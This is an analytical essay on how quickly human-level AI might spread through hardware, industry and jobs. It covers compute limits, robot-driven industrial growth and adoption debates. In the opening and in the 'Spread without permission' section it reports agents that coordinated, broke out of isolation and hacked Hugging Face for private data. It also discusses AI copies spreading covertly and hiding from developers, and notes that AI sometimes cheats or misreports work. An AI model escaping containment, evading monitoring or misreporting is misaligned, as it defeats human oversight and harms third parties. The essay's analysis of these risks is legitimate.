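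AI agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. Chan and colleagues recount how OpenAI set roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents to work on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. These agents could clearly work together, but an employer also needs agents to work on the right task.

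Larger groups also take more organising. Genewein and colleagues warn that this could quickly lead to diminishing returns, and they treat how a group's intelligence grows with its size as an open research question. Some copies will probably have to spend their time supervising others, but nobody can say what percentage to subtract from the total.

Coordination is likely to be harder for AI that spreads through the economy than for AI inside a laboratory, because copies that work for competing firms will have competing instructions. A laboratory can give all its copies the same goal.

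The largest reduction in the estimated number of copies may come from the compute each copy needs. The worked example assumes that a human-level AI needs no more compute than GPT-5 for the same amount of work, and Chan and colleagues make a similar assumption about expert-level AI. But the first such systems might succeed only by reasoning at great length, or by trying many approaches and keeping the best. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. At $10 per million tokens, that would buy 2.3 billion tokens, which is 2,300 times the worked example's allowance for a day's work.

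Someone who spends that much is probably directing many agents at once, so $23,000 isn't the price of one AI worker. But if matching a top researcher took 2.3 billion tokens a day, OpenAI's hardware in the example could support only about 28,000 such AIs. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, even a gap that large would close in about three years.

### Competition for the hardware

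Most of the chips that run models today already serve customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies are on course to invest nearly $700 billion in a year, and that the industry still isn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A company that moved its chips to internal research would have to turn away paying users, whose money it may need to pay for the chips.

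The developer doesn't control all of the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Those cloud companies also sell access to the developers' models on their own machines, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may be unable to reassign those machines to research. Much of Google's compute is unavailable even to Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it elsewhere.

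Human-level AI would make the competition fiercer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 can do a debugging job for $1 to $10 that would cost $50 to $100 in a software engineer's time. If an AI could do nearly all of an engineer's work at that price, employers would want far more copies than the hardware could run and could afford to pay several times as much for each. A developer would keep copies for its own research only if it expected them to be worth more there.

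An AI company might not need to keep many copies for its own research. Suppose that a human-level AI used ten times as much compute as GPT-5 for the same work, and that customers took seven-eighths of the hardware. That would leave 800,000 of the 64 million workers in the example. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000, so this would still be an enormous research department if the AIs were good enough to do the job. But it would be a tiny workforce for the whole world, with about one AI worker for every 6,000 people of working age.

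## Filling the world's computers and factories

OpenAI's hardware was no more than about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and factories can build more. The three-stage picture supposes that AI keeps spreading until it has filled the available room, but "room" can mean several things:

- Hardware saturation: AI runs on most of the hardware that suits it. AI would take most of the world's computing power and memory, idle chips would be rare, and nobody could add copies without building more chips.
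- Industrial saturation: AI and robots run most industry and build more of themselves. Output of steel, electricity and robots would grow by tens of percent a year, and a new factory would need almost no human labour.
- Labour saturation: AI does most of the work that people now do. This would show up in payrolls, and it depends on employers as much as on machines.
- Uninvited spread: copies run on machines whose owners never agreed to it. Investigators would keep finding them in unrelated places, and their number would go on rising after the developer tried to shut them down.

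One can happen without the others. AI that makes videos could fill every data centre on Earth while people still staffed every factory.

### How many AI chips the world has

Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports a July 2026 Epoch AI count of more than 60 very large data centres, some of them unfinished, with the combined computing power of about 12 million H100s. This is roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which puts the total at about 44 million H100-equivalents. *Weekly*, a chip-industry newsletter, quotes a New York Times figure of about 20 million actual chips. The two figures are consistent because newer chips are faster than the H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

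The total may be too high. The Decoder's figure in January was 15 million, and growth at the usual pace would have brought that to about 30 million by July. H100-equivalents also compare chips by their rated top speed, which real workloads seldom reach.

The stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But growth in sales has slowed. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The lower rate is the better guide to the future, because a stock can't keep growing faster than the additions to it grow.

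Most of this growth is in the United States, where 72% of AI compute has ended up since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. About 10% has gone to China. Hardware saturation could therefore be nearly complete while most countries have hardly any AI hardware.

### How long present growth would take

Existing AI chips are arguably saturated already. Hardly anybody buys one to do anything except AI, and there still aren't enough to meet demand. What matters for an intelligence explosion is how many chips there would have to be before AI labour rivalled human labour. The time to reach any target is:

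years = ln(target ÷ 44 million) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The table uses three targets. In the earlier example, 750,000 H100s running GPT-5 could match 64 million workers, or about 85 workers per chip. At that rate, matching the roughly 5 billion people of working age would take 59 million chips. A human-level AI might need ten times as much compute as GPT-5, which would raise the target to 590 million chips. The highest target is one H100 for each of the world's 8 billion people, because Epoch AI uses an estimate under which an H100 performs about as many operations per second as a human brain.

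The electricity figures assume 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other overheads. This was OpenAI's ratio at the end of 2025, when it had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of capacity and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Target | H100-equivalents | Years at 2.5-fold growth | Years at 3.3-fold growth | Electricity at 2025 efficiency |
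|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match all people of working age, at GPT-5's compute per worker | 59 million | 0.3 | 0.2 | 64 GW |
| The same, at ten times the compute | 590 million | 2.8 | 2.2 | 640 GW |
| One H100 per living person | 8 billion | 5.7 | 4.4 | 8,700 GW |

If the trend held, the world's stock of chips reached 59 million around November 2026. AI still hasn't replaced the world's workers, because GPT-5 can't do most of their jobs and many of the chips are used for training and experiments. So labour saturation requires more than a large enough stock of chips.

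The dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting figure. At 2.5-fold growth a year, starting from 30 million instead of 44 million delays each date by about five months. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, reaching one H100 per person would take nearly 13 years instead of six.

### Electricity, memory and money

Running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. To get this figure, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's maximum power draw by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overheads. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts AI's share of American electricity use at only a few percent, well below air conditioning's 12%. But data centres' power needs have roughly doubled each year. American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030, compared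 with an average of 120 GW for all of American industry in 2025.

One H100 per person would need about two and a half times the world's current electricity generation, which averages roughly 3,500 GW. More efficient chips would greatly reduce this requirement. OpenAI's computing power per gigawatt rose about 1.8-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If that rate of improvement continued, the requirement would fall to about 1,700 GW by the time the chips existed, or around half of the world's current generation.

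Supplying this much electricity would still be very hard. Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably keep up with demand this decade, since electricity costs little compared with chips and companies can build their own gas plants. Elon Musk's xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days, but to reach 1,700 GW in less than six years, the world would have to open nearly six sites of that size every day. At that rate of growth, the total would pass 400 GW by the start of 2030, whereas the upper end of a RAND forecast for that year, quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), is 327 GW. Electricity will probably slow the growth of AI hardware well before there is one H100 per person, though perhaps not in the next year or two.

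Memory is already in short supply. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026), which describes a forecast by the market researcher IDC. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. Cheap phones are affected most, with IDC expecting about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

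This is probably the best evidence that hardware saturation has begun, since AI is now displacing other uses of the same components. If AI takes half of the world's memory output and its needs grow 2.5-fold a year, it will use the equivalent of all of today's output within about nine months. After that, AI hardware can grow only as fast as memory makers build new factories or chip designers find ways to use less memory.

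The last constraint is money. An Anthropic-Amazon data centre equivalent to about 700,000 H100s cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 8 billion H100-equivalents would cost $400 trillion, more than three times the world's annual output. If a dollar bought 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, the trend that Genewein and colleagues use, the price would fall about tenfold before the target date. The total would still be around $40 trillion, while the largest cloud companies now invest nearly $700 billion a year.

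Those companies are running out of spare cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists the organization's June 2026 projection that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate. An August study of Anthropic on the same list nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

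Investors became less willing to pay in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026). Financing was among investors' worries (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). Existing chips keep running when share prices fall, and companies have already committed to much of the next few years' construction, but new money becomes more expensive just as the builders start to need it. Six years of 2.5-fold growth would require investors to keep paying through several such sell-offs, or AI to earn enough to pay for its own expansion.

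### How industry could build more of itself

So far, AI hardware has grown by taking a larger share of the world's electricity, memory and investment. Once that share is large, hardware can't grow much faster than the industries that supply it. The industrial loop is a way for those industries to grow faster too.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a feedback loop in which AI-controlled robots mine materials, make parts and assemble more robots. The robots also build power plants and factories, including chip factories, and the new chips run more AI to control more robots. (This is also one way AI could speed up its own improvement.) In today's economy, an extra factory is useless without people to staff it. If factories could make their own workers, each round of building would make the next one larger.

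*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the speed. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost and that technology otherwise doesn't improve. The calculation uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from every other industry in 2017, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder uses this data to work out the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself, a type of problem that the mathematician John von Neumann first solved.

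For a single industry, the arithmetic is simple:

growth rate = (yearly output − inputs used up − wear) ÷ capital

Suppose a robot-run complex has $100 million of equipment. Each year it makes $90 million of machinery and materials beyond what it uses up, and $11 million of its equipment wears out. After replacing the worn-out equipment, it can add $79 million more, so it grows at 79% a year. If the new equipment is put to use immediately, the complex doubles in about ten and a half months.

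With many industries, a steel mill also needs electricity, a power station needs steel, and both need machinery. A simplified form of the full problem is:

x = Ax + (g + d)Bx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A gives the materials each one uses up per unit of output, B gives the equipment each one needs, d is the rate at which equipment wears out, and g is the growth rate. The solution is the mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate without any running short. Consumer goods mostly drop out of this mix, while machinery, metals and construction expand.

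*The AI industrial explosion part 1*, which sets out the method at length, adds the cost of replacing people. It assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000. Working nearly around the clock, the robot does about $260,000 of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. An eight-chip server costs about $425,000 with its share of the data centre and, using a middling estimate of the brain's computing power, replaces more than a hundred workers. These costs are small compared with those of steel mills and power stations, so even a tenfold error in them only stretches the doubling time to a little over two years.

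*The AI industrial explosion part 3* drops the assumption that factories keep their 2017 methods. It allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and for production methods that use more labour, which robots would make abundant. With these changes, it estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

| Assumptions | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested, 2017 methods | About a year | Binder |
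| Half of output reinvested | 20 months | Binder |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to two years than one | Binder |
| Robots and computing ten times dearer, current factory hours | Just over two years | *Part 1* |
| Methods adapted to robot labour | Four to eight months | *Part 3* |
| Present rates of building factories and robots | A few years, or even months | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |

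According to *Part 1*, the one-year figure agrees with other estimates, including work by Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who studied the industrial explosion for Forethought. These estimates are good evidence that a robot economy could grow quickly, but they don't show that one is coming, because they all assume full automation.

The doubling times also apply to an economy that has already shifted to making machines. Today's economy makes few robots and few of the tools needed to build them. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double after suitable AI arrives. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Physical goods would at first become more expensive as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Factories might hire more people during the boom.

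Industry on Earth has a lot of room to grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts humanity's energy production at roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Raising it a hundredfold would require six to seven doublings. That would take about seven years if industry doubled every year, 11 years if it doubled every 20 months, and more than 150 years at the world economy's usual growth of 3%. Heat would eventually limit growth, because fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm it by tens of degrees.

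### What could stall the loop

Energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 4*. Every industry has a payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, and the slowest essential industry limits the growth of all the others. Oil would run short first. *Part 1* calculates that building an economy four times the size of today's would largely exhaust oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Solar panels with batteries, or nuclear plants, could replace fossil fuels, but growth would be somewhat slower.

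Other minerals matter less. Binder puts mining at about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs slows growth very little. Construction delays have a larger effect, because equipment produces nothing until its building is finished. Even when Binder includes these delays, the economy still doubles in well under two years. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

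Chips are more contentious. Readers of *Part 1* argued that chip production is so complex, and new plants take so long to build, that extra spending might not speed it up enough. The author replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, so the industry could start expanding early, but admitted that a chip bottleneck might be hidden in the tables' figures for a broader industry. The memory shortage supports the readers' argument. Memory is a small part of the world economy, and buyers have plenty of money, yet they can't get enough of it. Such a shortage might last only a few years, but with a one-year doubling time, losing three years would leave the economy one-eighth as large as it would otherwise have been.

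AI may also be unable to do some of the work. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works if most people can learn the remaining task quickly, but if that task were repairing the machines that make advanced chips, a shortage of the few thousand specialists who can do it would limit the whole economy.

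Some critics doubt that anyone would want so much output, and one reader of *Part 1* asked who would buy a car every other day. Consumers wouldn't have to buy most of the output, because it would be more machinery, and rival countries or companies might keep building for fear of falling behind. But the loop would then depend on competition or ambition rather than on ordinary demand. If the owners of the machines reinvested much less than half of the output, growth would be slower than in Binder's 20-month estimate.

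Governments could also forbid it. Binder expects regulation to slow the process but not stop it, since production would be enormously profitable and would move to whichever state or country allowed it. But he underrates how concentrated some supplies are. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, so a handful of governments could hold up chip production almost everywhere, provided they agreed to do it and kept agreeing as the potential profits grew.

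### How good robots are now

In March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". Robots have since improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. General-purpose language models can now also control robots. In Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, controlled a simulated humanoid and succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

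A 96% success rate is useful when a person is nearby to handle failures, but it isn't enough for a factory without people. If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds 96% of the time, the robot finishes the job without a mistake only 44% of the time. It can often try again, but some mistakes damage the part or stop the line. Picking and packing is also much easier than building a power station or maintaining a chip plant, and the industrial loop needs robots to do nearly all of this work.

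Binder argues that robots' bodies are already good enough and that robots mainly lack a competent controller. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots today. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder adds that some remote jobs require real-time control and physical prediction, so an AI that could do every remote job could use the same skills to run a machine.

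The argument is sound for an AI that can do every remote job. Real systems are uneven, though, and the first AI to match expert researchers may be much worse at moving objects. METR found very short time horizons for AI operating a computer through its screen, and most factory work is harder than clicking through a program. If physical skills do lag, a laboratory could have AI that can do AI research years before anyone has robots that can build more robots.

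### Spread without permission

AI could also spread without anyone buying it. In the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik suggests that a human-level AI able to distribute copies of itself over the internet might take control of human infrastructure, and so of the world, without first becoming more intelligent. Tomasik finds such scenarios more plausible than a superintelligence that rapidly improves itself.

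Such copies could matter even if they used only a small share of the world's hardware. Suppose they ran on 0.1% of the world's AI compute, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents. If running each copy took as little compute as running GPT-5, together they could do the work of nearly 4 million people. However, they might not be able to cooperate while hiding from their developer.

Hardware is the main obstacle. A two-terabyte model is easy to store and send, but it has to be in fast memory to run at a useful speed, and a typical home computer has less than a hundredth of the fast memory needed. The machines that can run such a model are expensive and belong mostly to a few firms. Five companies held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Customers are waiting for these chips, and any chip doing unauthorised work would show up as missing capacity in someone's accounts.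 The 44,000 chips in the example would also draw nearly 50 megawatts, as much as a large factory.

Monitoring isn't perfect. It didn't stop OpenAI's agents from getting onto the internet and breaking into Hugging Face. The scarcity of specialised chips also offers less protection over time. If the cost of running a given level of AI keeps falling about 13-fold a year, a model that needs a rack of these chips today could run on a much more ordinary machine in two or three years. Some capable models are already outside their developers' control because the developers publish them for anyone to download. In a controlled test that Epoch AI describes, one of these models, GLM 5.3, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

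But by then defenders would have better AI too, and a model that fits on ordinary machines would be much less capable than the best ones in data centres. AI spreading without permission is therefore a serious danger on a small scale, but the most capable AI is unlikely to fill the world's computers this way. Filling them requires owners who are willing to buy the chips and pay for the electricity.

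## Filling the world's work

Owners will keep buying chips only if somebody pays for the work that AI does on them. Labour saturation therefore depends on how fast employers hand work over to AI. Reports about the spread of AI often run together four very different things:

- Somebody has tried AI, perhaps once, to write a birthday poem.
- Somebody uses AI every day but still does the same job.
- A firm has given AI a whole task, such as answering refund requests, and no employee does it any more.
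- AI has replaced somebody, and the firm has one job fewer.

Everyone in a country could use AI daily without a single person losing a job.

### What the surveys measure

Gallup polls American employees about their own use of AI and publishes the results on a page called *Artificial Intelligence*. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about theirs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the bureau's latest figure, and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes the bureau's extra questions about tasks and jobs. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a worldwide company survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Microsoft estimates how many people in each country use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and explains its method in *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

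| Who | Share | Period | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 to 64 worldwide who used generative AI | 18.8% | April–June 2026 | Microsoft |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| US businesses that use AI | 25% | Late 2026 | Census Bureau |
| Companies that report any gain in operating profit from AI | 37% | May–June 2026 | McKinsey |
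| AI-using US businesses where AI does a task that an employee used to do | 10% | November 2025–February 2026 | Census Bureau |
| AI-using companies where AI helped shrink the workforce in the past year | 14% | May–June 2026 | McKinsey |
| US businesses where AI reduced employment in the past six months | 2% | November 2025–February 2026 | Census Bureau |

Microsoft's figure comes closest to measuring who has tried AI. The company takes anonymous usage data from its own products and adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. It counts anyone who has used AI at least once in three months. The worldwide share of working-age people using generative AI rose by one percentage point in the second quarter, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news service. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach half in early 2034. Use is above 70% in the United Arab Emirates and 64%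 in Singapore but only 33% in the United States, which ranks 21st, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The United States ranks this low despite having most of the world's AI chips.

Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology use AI daily, compared with 8% to 17% in most industries. These figures don't show whether a daily user spends five minutes or five hours with AI, but other evidence suggests that typical use is light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

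The Census figure is the hardest to interpret, because a business counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or the whole firm depends on it. A corner shop and a national bank also count equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but the full working paper puts the share at 32% when larger employers count for more. Individuals report even higher use, with about 41% of people using generative AI for work in a November 2025 survey cited in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Some of them probably use it without telling their employers.

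The Census series also isn't one continuous trend, because the bureau has changed its question twice. In November 2025, it stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, which raised the share of firms reporting AI use from about 10% to 18%. Since October 2026, the form has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI because of a presidential order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The new term covers ordinary products such as customer-service chatbots.

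### Tasks, jobs and profits

The best evidence on whether firms hand whole tasks to AI comes from the Census Bureau's extra questions. About 117,000 businesses answered them, only around 10% of those the bureau approached. Among firms that use AI, 44% said it helped employees with work they already did, 11% said it did something nobody had done before, and 10% said it took over a task from an employee. Since fewer than a fifth of firms used AI, fewer than 2% of all firms had handed over a task.

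Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI had done so for only a small number of tasks. Another 7.1% of them, or roughly one in 800 of all American firms, reported replacing "a large number". That share was up from 2.4% two years earlier, so the firms that hand over work are handing over more of it. These answers predate the models that METR found can complete day-long software tasks.

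Replacement is harder to count. Economists at Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, equal to about 0.13% of American jobs. Lichtenberg points out that this count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that firms blamed on AI but would have made anyway. The monthly numbers are erratic. Another tracker, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, recorded 38,579 such cuts in May and 1,265 in October. Goldman's model, which tries to include jobs that firms never create, put the net loss at about 11,000 a month in June.

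Employers have so far predicted their use of AI better than its effect on jobs. Business use is now 2.3 percentage points higher than firms forecast six months ago. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% now report that it did. Still, 39% expect cuts over the coming year. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over three years, a tiny change compared with labour saturation.

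The share of McKinsey's respondents who report any profit gain from AI is 37%, no higher than last year, although more companies now use AI throughout the business. AI may save little money, or competition may force companies to pass the savings on to customers. If every accounting firm halves its costs with AI and then cuts its prices to keep its clients, profits stay the same while AI does much of the accounting. Flat profits are therefore weak evidence about how much work AI does. The survey also relies on the impressions of 1,719 people, many of them senior managers, few of whom can know what their company would have earned without AI.

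### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case that AI will take decades to transform the economy in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. "Normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Invention, application and adoption are separate. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it. People and firms decide to use the products, and then organisations, customs and laws change around them.
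2. Each step has its own speed limit. Faster invention doesn't by itself make the later steps faster.
3. Applications that matter have to learn from real use. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, and mistakes are costly, so developers can't run millions of trials overnight.
4. Adoption moves at the speed at which people and institutions change their habits, training and rules.
5. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can hurt people, because of both caution and regulation.
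6. AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use. So its economic effects will be gradual, even if progress in AI methods is arbitrarily fast.

Few people would deny that invention and adoption differ. Most of the disagreement is about how much the speed limits slow adoption and whether much better AI would loosen them.

Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of predictive software in safety-critical decisions about people, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They also describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors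 already knew. A more capable AI might not make this mistake, but a hospital would still need to run a lengthy trial to find out.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, a faster start than the personal computer had. Yet AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, sums this up as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day.

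They expect people to keep working after AI has taken over most of today's tasks, because automated work becomes cheap and people move to whatever is left. More and more of the remaining work would be deciding what AI should do and checking that it does it. If one accountant supervised 20 AIs, AI would do nearly all of the accounting, but the accountant would still have a job. Labour saturation could therefore be well advanced without mass unemployment.

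### How long factories took to use electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electrification, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but until about 1920 electric power was "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand within reach of the shafts. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained very little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the factory around the flow of production. This took new buildings, new ways of organising work, and workers with different training and more freedom to make decisions, all of which firms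 had to discover by experiment.

If AI followed the same schedule, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, its full effect on productivity would begin to appear around 2062.

Offices show signs of the same pattern. According to Tabarrok, 64% of firms that use AI changed nothing about the business to do so, much like the owners who only swapped the engine. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the companies that gained most from AI had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. Well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and benefiting from AI, so redesign may not explain all of the difference in gains.

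But the example is much better evidence that reorganisation has to come first than that it takes 40 years. A factory building lasts for decades, and an owner with a working steam engine had good reason to wait until it wore out. An insurance company can change how it handles claims without putting up a new building, though it may still take years to agree on the new procedure, retrain the staff and satisfy the regulator.

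### Hiring an AI instead of installing one

Unlike an electric motor, a human-level AI could work out how it should fit into a workplace. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, raises the possibility of AI adapting itself to the job, whereas with earlier technologies people had to adapt the job to the machine. An employer would then take on an AI much as it takes on a new employee, giving it a company email account, access to the usual software and a colleague to ask when something is unclear.

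Employers already fill jobs quickly. American firms hire roughly five million people in a typical month, and at that rate it would take them less than three years to make as many hires as the country has jobs. This is close to an upper limit, because much of the hiring refills the same high-turnover jobs, and many of those are in kitchens and warehouses, where an AI would need a body.

Copying AIs could make the process faster still, because a firm would only have to teach an AI the unwritten rules of a workplace once. *Lab vs. Life* cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that Google could one day make a million copies of AIs equivalent to its star engineers, including their judgement and unwritten knowledge. But a bank that had trained an AI would probably not share it with a rival, so each company might still have to do its own training.

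The comparison with an employee assumes that AI can be trusted like one. A hospital that hires a nurse knows what the nurse's licence means, who is liable for a mistake and what to do about bad conduct, but it knows none of this about an AI nurse. Current AI systems also sometimes cheat or misreport their work. These problems may hardly matter for tasks such as drafting advertisements, where errors do little harm and are easy to spot.

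New firms could also bypass slow ones. *Lab vs. Life* mentions nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws. If AI-run firms began with 0.1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have half of it after nine years. If they tripled it instead, they would get there in less than six. Established companies would presumably copy them well before that. This is probably the strongest reply for software, marketing and other trades that anyone may enter. It is weaker for banks and hospitals, because new ones need the same licences as old ones.

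AI might even help companies adopt it. OpenAI has sent its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their operations, and a human-level AI could do that job for far more customers. AI already helps some companies build their own software. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their company had decided not to buy a software product because AI coding tools let its own staff build it.

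Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that many of the bottlenecks lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. An AI could write a replacement system much faster than people could, but somebody would still have to pay for it, certify it and switch over without grounding the country's aircraft. They believe that even AI that improves itself wouldn't remove obstacles like these, but they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives.

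Critics also question the use of history. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to mental work. If machines replace brain power too, it isn't clear what people would turn to. This is a serious problem for the expectation that workers will always move to tasks AI can't do, since a human-level AI could do most of the new tasks as well. People might still supervise AI because the law requires it or customers prefer it, but those reasons could weaken as AI became more reliable.

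The adoption figures don't yet show which side is right. Today's AI isn't human-level, so employers haven't been able to hire anything like the worker the critics have in mind.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars allow a partial test, because they already match or beat people at one narrow job. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

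On November 11, 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one with no fix yet.

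This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Waymo's good average record didn't stop a regulator from responding to a few strange failures. The regulator had some reason for this, because millions of ordinary miles reveal little about how a car behaves at a rare kind of roadblock. The cars also share the same software, so when several Waymos drive into a closed road, every other Waymo might do the same. A fault in one copy can take a whole workforce off the job at once, which doesn't happen with human staff. A repair can reach every copy just as quickly, if the engineers can find one.

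When *Lab vs. Life* appeared, Waymo's self-driving technology had been in development for about 20 years, and its cars still didn't carry passengers on freeways or in snow. By comparison, the game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in a few hours, because losing a game is harmless, while a car crash may kill somebody. Most of Waymo's 20 years passed before the cars could drive safely on their own, so the delay is evidence that AI for dangerous work takes a long time to build. It is much weaker evidence that people are slow to use such AI once it works.

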